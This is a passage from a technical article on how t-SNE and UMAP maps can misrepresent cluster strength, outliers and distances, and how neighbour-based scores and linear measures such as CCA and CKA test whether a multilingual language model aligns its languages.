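The first factor is the same for every j, so it cancels with the same factor in the denominator, whatever the value of σᵢ. The perplexity search therefore finds the same σᵢ as before, and t-SNE produces the same map from the same initialisation.

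Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two sentences in the same language and 4 between sentences in different languages. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = .5, which is a clear separation. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the score falls to about .015. The map is identical in both cases, although in the second the languages have almost no separation relative to the distances within them.

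We can build such data by giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, set to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance. This takes one new dimension per point, but a network's activations have a fixed number of dimensions, so real activations can usually only approximate the shift.

Bergam and colleagues prove that any data set with a positive silhouette score, a common measure of cluster strength, has an "impostor" with a score arbitrarily close to zero and the same set of possible t-SNE maps. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score near zero. The same holds for two other common measures of cluster strength.

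They also built an impostor of a real dataset, a standard one that describes each of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the original and the impostor are almost indistinguishable, although the distances between the impostor's points are nearly all equal. Researchers often reduce data with PCA before running t-SNE, and the cancellation is then no longer exact. But in a test on 1,000 artificial points, data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps after PCA.

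UMAP's map of the blood-cell impostor also looked broadly the same, although the clusters moved. The shift leaves the lists of neighbours unchanged, so this result fits Damrich and Hamprecht's finding that the weights hardly affect UMAP's maps.

### A fault, or resistance to noise?

The impostor keeps each point's neighbours in the same order. If a sentence's 50 nearest neighbours in the original data are all French, the same 50 sentences are its nearest neighbours in the impostor. In this sense its clusters are real, but the map misrepresents how strong they are. Whether the clusters count as false therefore depends on whether "cluster" means a group of mutual neighbours or a group that lies far from everything else.

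Ignoring the shift can be useful, because independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Random noise with a standard deviation of .08 in each of 768 coordinates adds about 10, so the squared distances of 1 and 4 in the example become about 11 and 14, with a typical error of around .6 for each pair. The silhouette score drops from .5 to about .11. But the difference of 3 is still several times the error, so nearly all of a sentence's nearest neighbours are still in its own language. t-SNE discards the 10 and shows the two languages, which is what most users would want. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this use and cite earlier work on it.

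Arora and colleagues present the same behaviour as a success, showing that t-SNE can separate Gaussian clouds whose centres are much closer together than the radius of each cloud. In their illustration, ten clouds have centres half a radius apart. In high dimensions, two points in the same cloud are about 1.41 radii apart and two points in different clouds about 1.5, which gives a silhouette score of only about .06. A t-SNE map still shows the ten groups, while PCA blurs them together. Because t-SNE makes even faint clusters visible, a reader can't tell from the map whether a cluster is faint or strong.

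The problem is worst when nearly all the distances are equal, because small errors then determine which points count as neighbours. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes of this size produced completely different t-SNE maps, some with clear clusters, and UMAP was just as unstable. They also prove that any two maps t-SNE can converge to can come from data sets with almost identical distances. They chose the changes deliberately, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. However, distances in high-dimensional data do tend to be nearly equal.

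Random data with no clusters can still produce them on the map. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE map showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2, but they disappeared at a perplexity of 30. Two points in such a cloud are typically about 14 apart, give or take 1, so no point has close neighbours. But a perplexity of 2 concentrates most of each point's affinity on the few points that happen to be slightly nearer, and t-SNE pulls these together.

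Li and Mossel's analysis suggests that an ideal map of structureless data would put all the points in almost the same place. The layout with the lowest loss puts them on exactly the same spot when they are all equally far apart in the data, and nearly does so for random points on a high-dimensional sphere if σ is fixed. Li and Mossel then removed a thin band around the middle of the sphere to create two halves, which Arora and colleagues' result suggests t-SNE should separate. Li and Mossel's numerical examples mostly support a mixed outcome, in which all the points lie very close together but the two halves are distinct at a finer scale. Plotting software stretches the axes to fit the points, so a reader would see what look like two ordinary clusters, with no sign of how close together they are.

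*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of interpreting these maps to the lack of a fixed rule for converting an activation into a position. Each point's position depends on all the other points in the data set, so it is hard to tell which features of the map come from the data. The paper approximates such a rule by working out where a new input would land, and uses it to study distortions, including spurious clusters.

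### What a few points can do

Each point's position depends on the whole data set, so adding one point can change the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, points in these clouds are about 63 from one another but only about 45 from the centre, so the added point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. t-SNE therefore assigns it a large share of each point's affinity, which leaves less for other points in the same cloud. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

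A test on 2,225 BBC news articles is closer to how this field uses maps. Bergam and colleagues took activations from RoBERTa, an English language model related to BERT, and used the silhouette score to measure how well the map separated five topics, such as sport and politics. Adding 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, could halve that score. So colours may mix on a map because of a minority of central points, even when the other activations have clear clusters. These points were again a deliberate attack, and the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary sentences have the same effect.

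Conversely, t-SNE can hide how far an outlier is from the other points. Adding 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles barely affected the topic clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the rest of the map. t-SNE assigns all of each activation's affinity to its neighbours, however distant they are, so the map has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large data sets, the gap between a single point and the rest of a finished t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice they seldom saw gaps above 0.2 times the width.

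They also compared t-SNE with PCA on 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge.

### How much of the neighbourhood structure can fit

Some errors would remain even with a better loss. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represent a data set as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. They ask how many dimensions a layout needs to place all linked pairs closer than some distance r and all unlinked pairs at least r apart. For almost every graph on N points, a layout in ordinary Euclidean space needs at least about N/15 dimensions, which is more than 300 for 5,000 points. The requirement falls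 if unlinked pairs may be somewhat closer than r and distance may be measured in any consistent way, but it still grows with log N. Two dimensions are therefore too few for almost all large graphs.

The result for "almost every graph" is weaker evidence about real data than it may seem, because a typical graph links about half of all pairs at random, while a neighbour graph of activations links each sentence to a few others based on distance. For sparse graphs with the same number of links at every point, Snoeck and colleagues find that the minimum number of dimensions grows slightly more slowly than log N. With 5,000 points and 15 links each, their formula gives a minimum of only about 1.4 dimensions, so it doesn't rule out a perfect flat map of that size. Measured losses are better evidence about maps of this kind. On MNIST, for example, default t-SNE kept 34% of nearest neighbours.

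Even when the data form strong clusters, with every pair in a cluster linked, the minimum number of dimensions still grows with log N if the layout must leave a margin between neighbours and non-neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues see no conflict between this result and Arora and colleagues' guarantee, because a map can show the right clusters while misplacing neighbours within them. A map of a multilingual network could therefore correctly show French as a group and still be a poor guide to which French sentences resemble one another.

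### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about how much this matters in practice, because they use t-SNE and UMAP to identify cell types from gene activity. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argued that neither method is reliable for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues summarise its evidence as showing that the maps distort distances heavily and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. Chari and Pachter also wrote a program that fits cells into any chosen outline, including an elephant. By their measures, which compare distances on the map with distances in the gene data, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that the usual maps are similarly arbitrary.

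Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They accepted that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but argued that distance is the wrong test for methods that aim to preserve neighbours. They measured how many of a cell's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours on the map, and how well the map keeps cells of the same type together. t-SNE and UMAP clearly outperformed the elephant-shaped map on these measures.

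The two sides disagree less about the maps than about what people use them for. Lause and colleagues argue more convincingly that the maps are not arbitrary, since an arbitrary layout would not keep cells of one type together. But Chari and Pachter's measurements show conclusively that distances cannot be read from a map, as a researcher does when calling two languages "far apart" because their clusters are.

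### What separation, mixing and distance can support

Suppose a map shows English and French sentences as two clusters with a clear gap. t-SNE's loss penalises separating real neighbours more than any other error, so few pairs with strong affinities are likely to be split across the gap unless the program has stopped at a poor layout. A reader can reasonably infer that most sentences have their nearest neighbours in their own language. The match between clusters and languages is unlikely to be due to chance, because the program never uses the language labels. If the two languages are equally common, a random clump of ten sentences will be all one language only once in 512 times. This argument doesn't apply to a cluster that matches no independent label, so a researcher who discovers a new subgroup on the map needs other evidence for it.

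The gap does not show how strong the separation is, and it does not count against alignment, since a constant offset can produce it.

Mixed colours on the map are weaker evidence than separate ones. t-SNE's loss penalises placing unrelated sentences together only slightly, and the method can miss real clusters, so the mixing may be an artefact. Even genuine mixing means only that language has little influence on which sentences are nearest. If a sentence's neighbours are about 1 away and the language offset is 0.1, the offset raises the distance to a French neighbour from 1 to only 1.005. The colours would mix on the map, yet a linear classifier could identify every sentence's language if nothing else varied in the direction of the offset.

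A reader can safely infer almost nothing from the distance between groups on the map. Spanish may appear beside Italian because many sentences have near neighbours in the other language, or only because the two clusters started next to each other in the layout. The map may also put a few garbled sentences at the edge of an ordinary cluster when their activations lie far from all the rest. To claim that English is closer to French than to Japanese inside a network, a researcher has to measure the distances between the activations.

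## How can one test whether a particular map is sound?

The first check is to redraw the map with a different random seed, starting layout, perplexity and sample of sentences, and see which features remain.

### Drawing the map again

The broad arrangement of clusters in a standard t-SNE map often depends strongly on the random seed, as Kobak and Berens (2019) note in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*. Two maps are hard to compare by eye because one may be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. Procrustes analysis removes such differences by centring both maps and rotating or flipping one to match the other as closely as possible. It then measures the root-mean-square distance between corresponding points. Dividing this by the root-mean-square distance of the points from the centre gives a score of 0 for identical maps. In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026)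 used a relative of t-SNE to map graphs such as citation networks, and random starts alone produced differences of roughly 17 to 27%. However, the score also rises when two clusters merely swap places, even if every neighbourhood stays intact.

The evidence that UMAP owes its better global structure to its starting layout comes from Kobak and Linderman, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). In 2019 Becht and colleagues had published a comparison on cell data that favoured UMAP but started only t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman reran it on the same three data sets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, with both kinds of start for both methods. One measure was the correlation between distances on the map and distances in the data. The other was the correlation between the cells' coordinates on a map of 200,000 cells and on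 the full map. The ranges cover the three data sets:

| Method and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | .30 to .70 | .49 to .98 |
| UMAP, random | .14 to .41 | .21 to .24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | .28 to .66 | .92 to .98 |
| t-SNE, random | .18 to .36 | .06 to .33 |

They also drew 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a torn, tangled web when started at random. Both methods recovered the circle from the better starts.

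A stable map can still be inaccurate. On one of the three data sets, t-SNE with a PCA start produced layouts that correlated at .92 between runs, but distances on the map correlated with the original distances at only .28. With a PCA start, different seeds also agree almost automatically, because every run begins from the same positions. A researcher who publishes such a map therefore needs to run some random starts too, to learn which features depend on the PCA start. Kobak and Berens argue that a random start is more likely than a PCA start to add artificial structure. That is a good reason to prefer PCA, but the arrangement of language clusters on the map then comes largely from the PCA plot, which the researcher could show directly.

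If a cluster splits when t-SNE is rerun with a new seed, only the layout has changed, because the seed does not affect the affinities. Changing the perplexity alters the affinities as well as the layout, so a split may then reflect a real difference between small and large neighbourhoods. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects by starting from the same positions for every value of the setting they study.

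Finally, one can vary the data. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) made slight changes of three kinds to five data sets. They resampled the data with replacement to between 90 and 110% of its original size, duplicated outliers to add up to 10% more points, or added random noise at a strength of up to .02 relative to the range of the data. They made ten altered copies at each strength and ran t-SNE and UMAP on each copy with five seeds and default settings. They scored the maps mainly on trustworthiness, which falls when a map creates false neighbours, and continuity, which falls when it separates real ones.

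t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both measures, but its maps were not always stable. On 20 Newsgroups, the only text among the five data sets, t-SNE's scores fell more sharply as the sample shrank. Noise lowered both methods' scores substantially on cells from the worm *C. elegans*. On a set of blood cells, duplicated outliers clearly reduced t-SNE's trustworthiness, though it stayed above UMAP's throughout. With only 2% duplicates, one class of blood cells spread out on the t-SNE map and mixed with another. UMAP did worse in other tests. On a rolled-up sheet of 2,000 points, it was the method most sensitive to noise, and distances varied much more between its maps of resampled data than between t-SNE's, although both had similar average trustworthiness.

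Neither method is therefore consistently more stable, and Hasan and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable change. None of their data sets contains activations, so researchers studying a language model would have to run the test on their own data. Running it with one type of perturbation on about 6,200 cells took 43 minutes on average on a laptop.

Rerunning the embedding with different seeds can't reveal an error that every run shares. If the additive shift described in the previous section has made a faint cluster look strong, the cluster will look just as strong in every run.

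### Scoring the neighbours

Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour recall compare each point's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest neighbours among the activations. Let Aᵢ be the neighbours of point i among the activations and Mᵢ its neighbours on the map. The standard formulas for the first two, which *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method with Improved Topology Representing* sets out, are

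trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − k), over every j in Mᵢ but not in Aᵢ

continuity = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ − k), over every j in Aᵢ but not in Mᵢ

where aᵢⱼ is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the activations (1 for the nearest) and mᵢⱼ is its rank on the map. Both scores are 1 if the map keeps every neighbour. Neighbour recall ignores ranks and gives the share of neighbours that the map keeps:

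recall = (1/Nk) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

*Efficient visualization of chemical space* (2026) uses this measure, under the name of nearest neighbour preservation, alongside the other two.

Suppose the activations of five sentences, P, Q, R, S and T, lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A map keeps the first four in place but puts T at −0.5, next to P. With k = 1, the factor in front of the sums is 1/15. P and T are each other's nearest neighbour on the map, but in the activations each is only the other's fourth-nearest. Each of these false neighbours adds 3 to the trustworthiness sum, so trustworthiness is 1 − 6/15 = .60. P's real nearest neighbour, Q, ranks second on the map, which adds 1 to the continuity sum. T's real nearest neighbour, S, ranks fourth, which adds 3. Continuity is therefore 1 − 4/15 = .73. Three of the five points, Q, R and S, keep their nearest neighbours, so recall is 3/5 = .60.

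With thousands of points, the first two scores can stay very high even when a map is poor. If a map of 5,000 sentences replaces all 15 nearest neighbours of every sentence with sentences whose real rank is 65 on average, recall at k = 15 is 0, but trustworthiness is still .99. Neighbour recall is stricter, although its values look low even for ordinary maps. Böhm and colleagues measured a recall of 34% for t-SNE on MNIST with k = 15. A random layout of 5,000 sentences would score about .3% at the same k.

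A map can also have a good average score and still show a false border. Suppose the English and French activations blend into each other, but the map separates them cleanly. Only the sentences along the border lose neighbours. If these are 2% of the 5,000 sentences, and half of each one's 15 nearest neighbours drop to a rank of about 2,500 on the map, continuity falls by only .005. Trustworthiness hardly changes, because the new neighbours were already just outside the nearest 15. The map would score above .99 on both measures and still misrepresent the one feature the researcher wants to interpret. Scores for individual points help to detect this, especially near the border. Hasan and colleagues report the points with the most variable scores separately, because an average over all points can hide local changes. For PCA on the worm data, duplicating 10% of the points as outliers reduced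 the average continuity of these most variable points from .87 to .76.

All three scores depend only on the order of neighbours. The additive shift leaves that order unchanged, so the scores can't distinguish a strong cluster from a faint one.

### Finding unreliable points

To find points that a map may have misplaced, one can ask how far a point would move if its activation were slightly different. Running t-SNE again for each point would be slow and would also move all the others. Liu, Ma and Zhong avoid this with the leave-one-out method in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They freeze every other point on the map and compute the position that minimises the loss for the remaining one. This gives a function f from any activation x to a position f(x). Their perturbation score for point i is

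max |f(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ|

where yᵢ is the point's current position, λ is a step length that the user chooses, and e runs over the first three principal directions of the data and their opposites. A high score means that a moderate change to the activation would move the point a long way on the map.

To see why some points jump, Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, which t-SNE displayed as two separate clusters. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, it jumped from one cluster to the other. Their analysis shows that, near the midpoint between two distant clusters, the force on a point at y is roughly proportional to

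y∥ − y⊥ + εθ

Here θ points from the midpoint to the centre of one cluster, y∥ and y⊥ are the parts of y along and across that line, and ε measures how much more similar the new point is to that cluster than to the other. The first term pushes the point further from the middle in whichever direction it has already moved. At the midpoint only εθ remains, so a tiny difference in similarity determines which cluster the point joins. So a sentence whose activation lies halfway between two groups can't stay between them on the map.

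They found the same pattern in the activations of ResNet-18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. t-SNE produced well-separated clusters, even though the network's predictions for some of the images in them were uncertain. Many of these images had high perturbation scores. Zhong adds in a blog post on the work that they also looked ambiguous to a human viewer and that t-SNE had placed them at the edges of clusters.

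In a harder test, they added photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. t-SNE placed some of these in the clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although their activations had features of both the textures and the CIFAR-10 images. Perturbation scores separated the misplaced textures from the cluster's own images with an average AUROC of .75, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misplaced texture scores higher than a randomly chosen image from the cluster. Guessing would give .5, and kernel PCA, a standard way of finding outliers, reached .698. The perturbation score is therefore useful, but it misses many misplaced points and is only modestly better than the older method. In the multilingual case, if t-SNE pulls sentences that mix English and French into one language's cluster or the other, the border between the languages will look cleaner than it is.

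The method assumes that adding or changing one point hardly affects the others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding one point moved the rest by 4 to 7% of the map's overall size with 1,000 points, and by 3 to 4% with 5,000. But they started the second run from the first map, which makes large changes less likely. In Bergam and colleagues' experiment, one central point made two clusters disappear, which shows that the assumption can fail badly. Liu and colleagues also warn that the starting layout and the optimisation program can cause distortions that their scores don't detect. For instance, if t-SNE puts a whole language cluster in the wrong place, each sentence's position within the cluster may still be stable.

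They propose a second score for spurious fragments, the singularity score, which measures how sensitive a point's position is to an infinitesimal change in its activation. They compute it at a range of perplexities and recommend choosing one near the value where the highest scores stop falling rapidly. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25. The singularity score takes about 16 seconds to compute for 5,000 points. Computing the perturbation score exactly takes 35 seconds per point, or about two days for all 5,000, but their shortcuts reduce this to less than an hour.

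*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) describes a more direct check, which scores each cell's reliability by comparing its neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the original data. According to Liu and colleagues, scDEED correlates the distances to a cell's neighbours in the two spaces and tests the result against permuted data, in which any agreement is due to chance. It labels a cell dubious if the cell scores no better than it would in permuted data. Xia and colleagues also use the method to choose the map's settings by minimising the number of dubious cells.

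The two approaches can disagree. On a rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had wrongly torn in two, perturbation scores were high exactly along the tear, while scDEED marked most points as dubious and did not locate the tear. Liu and colleagues chose this artificial example, so it doesn't show that their perturbation method is better in general. But it does show that scDEED can reveal that a neighbourhood is poor, while a perturbation score can reveal where the map has turned a gradual change into a gap. Neither can confirm that languages have merged, because neither uses the language labels.

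### Testing the claim about languages

If the claim is that a network has merged languages in the sense of overlap, one can test it on the activations without a map. For each sentence, find the k nearest activations and compute the share that belong to other languages:

sᵢ = (number of i's k nearest neighbours in another language) / k

Averaging this over all sentences gives the amount of neighbour mixing. Repeating the calculation on the map's coordinates shows whether the map represents the mixing correctly. The first calculation has to use the full activations, not activations reduced with PCA for the map.

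A mixing value means little without a baseline. If language had no influence, about 90% of a sentence's neighbours would be in other languages with ten equally common languages, and 50% with two. Shuffling the language labels at random and repeating the calculation gives this baseline, even when some languages are more common than others. The neighbour lists stay the same, so a thousand shuffles take little time. If the embedding method itself uses the labels, however, the researcher has to refit the embedding after every shuffle. *Using slisemap to interpret physical data* does this for a method that explains predictions, and compares its loss on real and permuted target values.

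Suppose a study has 2,500 English and 2,500 French sentences, and mixing is .50 when the labels are shuffled. If mixing is .35 in the activations but .05 on the map, the map exaggerates a weak preference for same-language neighbours into near-complete separation. If it is .05 in the activations but .35 on the map, the map hides a real separation. If both are .05, the map correctly shows that sentences mostly have neighbours in their own language.

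The size of the difference from the baseline matters more than its statistical significance. With 5,000 sentences and k = 15, shuffled values vary by only about .002 or .003 around .50. A value of .49 would therefore be highly significant, although the languages would be almost completely mixed.

Shuffling language labels can't correct for differences in genre or topic between the languages sampled. Using parallel sentences avoids this problem. The researcher can then shuffle labels only among translations of the same sentence, so that every shuffled "language" still contains each meaning once.

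van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, developed a related test that uses the affinities from which t-SNE or UMAP makes the map. For each point, their precision is the share of its total affinity that goes to points with the same label. A weighted version of neighbour mixing is therefore 1 minus precision. Their recall (which differs from neighbour recall) measures whether the points with one label are connected to one another:

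recall = T / (T + αF + (1 − α)F′)

For a given point, T is the number of points with the same label that link to it directly, and F is the number that do not. F′ counts only those that it can't reach even through a chain of links between points with that label. With α = 1, full recall requires a direct link to every point with the same label. With α = 0, it requires only that such a chain connects the point to each of them.

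They tested the two measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many pieces. At perplexities of 5 and above, each cluster was connected. Precision began to fall above a perplexity of 68 and was .37 at 149. It would be .33 if every point gave equal affinity to all the others, so at 149 the affinities contained almost no trace of the clusters.

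Both measures are calculated before the method lays out any points, so they can also be used to identify errors that arise in the layout. In a UMAP map of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. Recall showed that the affinities connected the whole class, so the layout had caused the split. Another run with the same settings kept the class together.

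The split version of the map also had a worse silhouette score. But as van der Hoorn and colleagues point out, a score calculated only from the map can show which of two maps has clearer clusters, but not whether a split is an artefact. Running a clustering program on the map's coordinates has the same limitation, because the program finds the clumps that t-SNE or UMAP has already made. Its result is not independent evidence that they exist in the activations. And where strong and faint clusters give the same t-SNE map, no score calculated from the map can distinguish them. Chari and Pachter describe a practical consequence in cell biology, where a standard program for inferring how cells develop could produce false paths when it used neighbours from the map.

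Precision and recall depend on the labels and on the perplexity or n_neighbors setting. They describe the method's affinities, which an additive shift may leave unchanged. Neighbour mixing doesn't depend on the map's settings, but it does depend on k, the distance measure and the pooling method, so a result that holds for only one choice of these is weak. Neighbour mixing also reflects only the order of neighbours, so it is useful to add the silhouette score of the activations, which measures how large the separation is.

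High neighbour mixing is evidence that the languages overlap, but it does not establish shared use. Low mixing is evidence against overlap, though the languages may still be aligned. To test whether a constant offset between languages causes the low mixing, the researcher can subtract each language's mean, as Libovický and colleagues did, and recalculate the mixing. If it rises from .05 to nearly .50, the offset was keeping the languages apart. If it stays low, the languages differ in some other way, and a linear map might still align them.

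## How do canonical correlation and related linear measures answer the same question?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and related measures give a number instead of a picture. They use the pairing of rows in X and Y, and remove any constant offset before comparing them. Researchers first used them to compare separate networks, whose neurons have no common order. Those who study multilingual models use them to compare a model's English activations with its French activations.

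### Canonical correlation

The calculation starts by subtracting each column's mean from X and from Y, so that every coordinate averages 0 over the n sentences. In the formulas below, X and Y are these centred matrices. A weight vector w turns each English sentence into a single score, a weighted sum of its coordinates, and Xw is the list of all n scores. Another weight vector s gives the French scores Ys. The correlation between the two lists is

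(Xw)·(Ys) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Ys‖)

CCA chooses the weights w and s to maximise the correlation between the two languages' scores. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then chooses new weights whose scores correlate as strongly as possible with each other while being uncorrelated with the earlier scores. With d coordinates per language and enough sentences, repeating this step gives d correlations in decreasing order.

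Matrix algebra gives all of them at once. Suppose X = Q_X R_X, where the columns of Q_X have length 1, are at right angles and span the same space as the columns of X. With u = R_X w, the scores are Xw = Q_X u, and their length is simply the length of u. The same step for Y turns the problem into

ρ₁ = max uᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)v, over all u and v of length 1

The solution is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the other singular values are the remaining canonical correlations. Researchers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares:

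ρ̄ = (1/d) Σρᵢ and R² = (1/d) Σρᵢ²

Replacing X with Q_X puts all directions on the same scale, so a direction along which sentences barely differ counts as much as one that accounts for most of the variation.

### Weighting the directions

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued in *SVCCA* that many of the low-variance directions are noise. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, they kept only the 25 most important directions and got nearly the same accuracy as with the whole layer. SVCCA therefore applies PCA to each matrix, keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, runs CCA on them and averages the correlations.

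Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, preferred a weighted average to a cut-off. Their measure is

PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

where hᵢ is the i-th list of English scores, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A correlation gets a large weight if its scores account for much of the original activations. Morcos and colleagues tested this on artificial data with some shared and some unshared dimensions. As the share of unshared dimensions grew, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less and PWCCA stayed largely stable. But the weights depend only on X, so comparing English with French can give a different score from comparing French with English.

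Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA, which doesn't search for matching directions. XXᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns that holds the dot product of every pair of English sentences, and YYᵀ is the same table for French. If the two languages have the same arrangement, the high and low values lie in the same places. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long lists of numbers, and it simplifies to

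CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It can also be written in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ·bⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance along the i-th principal direction of X, and aᵢ is the list of scores on that direction, scaled to length 1. The terms μⱼ and bⱼ are defined the same way for Y. Removing the variances from the numerator and dividing by d gives the mean squared canonical correlation, so CKA resembles CCA with more weight on high-variance directions.

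A small example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose each language's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The languages agree perfectly on one coordinate and are unrelated on the other, and one coordinate has 100 times the variance of the other.

| Measure | Shared coordinate has the larger variance | Shared coordinate has the smaller variance |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | .50 | .50 |
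| SVCCA | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | .91 | .09 |
| Linear CKA | .9999 | .0001 |

SVCCA discards the smaller coordinate in both cases because the larger one explains just over 99% of the variance. The four measures differ here only in how much weight they give each coordinate. Kornblith and colleagues also show that CCA and linear CKA are limiting cases of a regularised form of CCA that penalises low-variance directions. With suitable normalisation, this form equals ordinary CCA when the penalty is zero and approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows without limit.

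### What each measure ignores

If a kind of change to one set of activations never affects a measure, the measure can't detect differences of that kind. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the choice of measure as a decision about which properties of activations are arbitrary and which are fundamental.

| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
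|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored only if PCA keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | ignored | not ignored | ignored | not ignored |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | not ignored |

The last three columns follow Kornblith and colleagues. The first can be derived from the centring step, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists it explicitly.

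Later papers disagree about which transformations affect PWCCA. Del and Fishel state that rotation affects none of these measures, including PWCCA, but the formula supports Kornblith and colleagues. Suppose X has two columns, h₁ + h₂ and h₂, where h₁ has a canonical correlation of 1 with the other language and h₂ has one of 0. The weights are 1 and 2, so PWCCA is .33. Rotating X by 45 degrees leaves the canonical correlations unchanged but makes the weights equal, so PWCCA rises to .50. Rotating Y, or applying any other invertible linear map to it, leaves PWCCA unchanged because Y doesn't enter the weights. Klabunde and colleagues' table wrongly lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the neurons. Reordering the columns of X only reorders the terms of the sum in αᵢ.

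PWCCA changes when X is rotated because its weights use the absolute values of dot products. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations instead turns PWCCA into the R² of a linear regression that predicts X from Y. This R² doesn't change when X is rotated.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore every invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because a layer's output usually passes through a linear map next, and adjusting that map's weights could undo any such change. Kornblith and colleagues replied that an invertible linear map can still change how a network trains, since gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. They also found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score to a pair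 of networks that agree only on their large components as to a pair that agree only on their small ones, as CCA does in the table of two coordinates.

Both arguments concern separate networks. The later layers of a multilingual network can't undo a rotation for French alone, so Del and Fishel propose Average Neuron-Wise Correlation. It correlates each neuron's values on English sentences with the same neuron's values on their translations, then averages over neurons. CCA and CKA are both 1 for the quarter turn in the opening section if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, while the neuron-wise correlation is 0. Neuron-wise correlation is a stricter test of whether later layers could process both languages in the same way, though it doesn't measure what those layers do.

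### The same sentences on a map and in a correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure alignment, meaning how well a linear map W and a constant offset c can turn one set of activations, X, into another, Y (Y ≈ XW + c). CCA reaches 1 when an invertible W fits exactly, whereas CKA also requires W to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection and uniform scaling. Both measures ignore c, but a two-dimensional map of the raw activations keeps it and so reflects whether the two sets overlap. The map and the linear measures can therefore give opposite impressions of the same network even when both are correct.

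Take 100 English sentences whose activations are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that any two have a squared distance of 2. Let each French translation have the same activation as the English sentence plus an offset c, which is at right angles to all of them. Two offsets, with squared lengths of 1 and 9, give these squared distances from any English sentence:

| To | Squared offset 1 | Squared offset 9 |
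|---|---|---|
| Its French translation | 1 | 9 |
| Each other English sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Each other French sentence | 3 | 11 |

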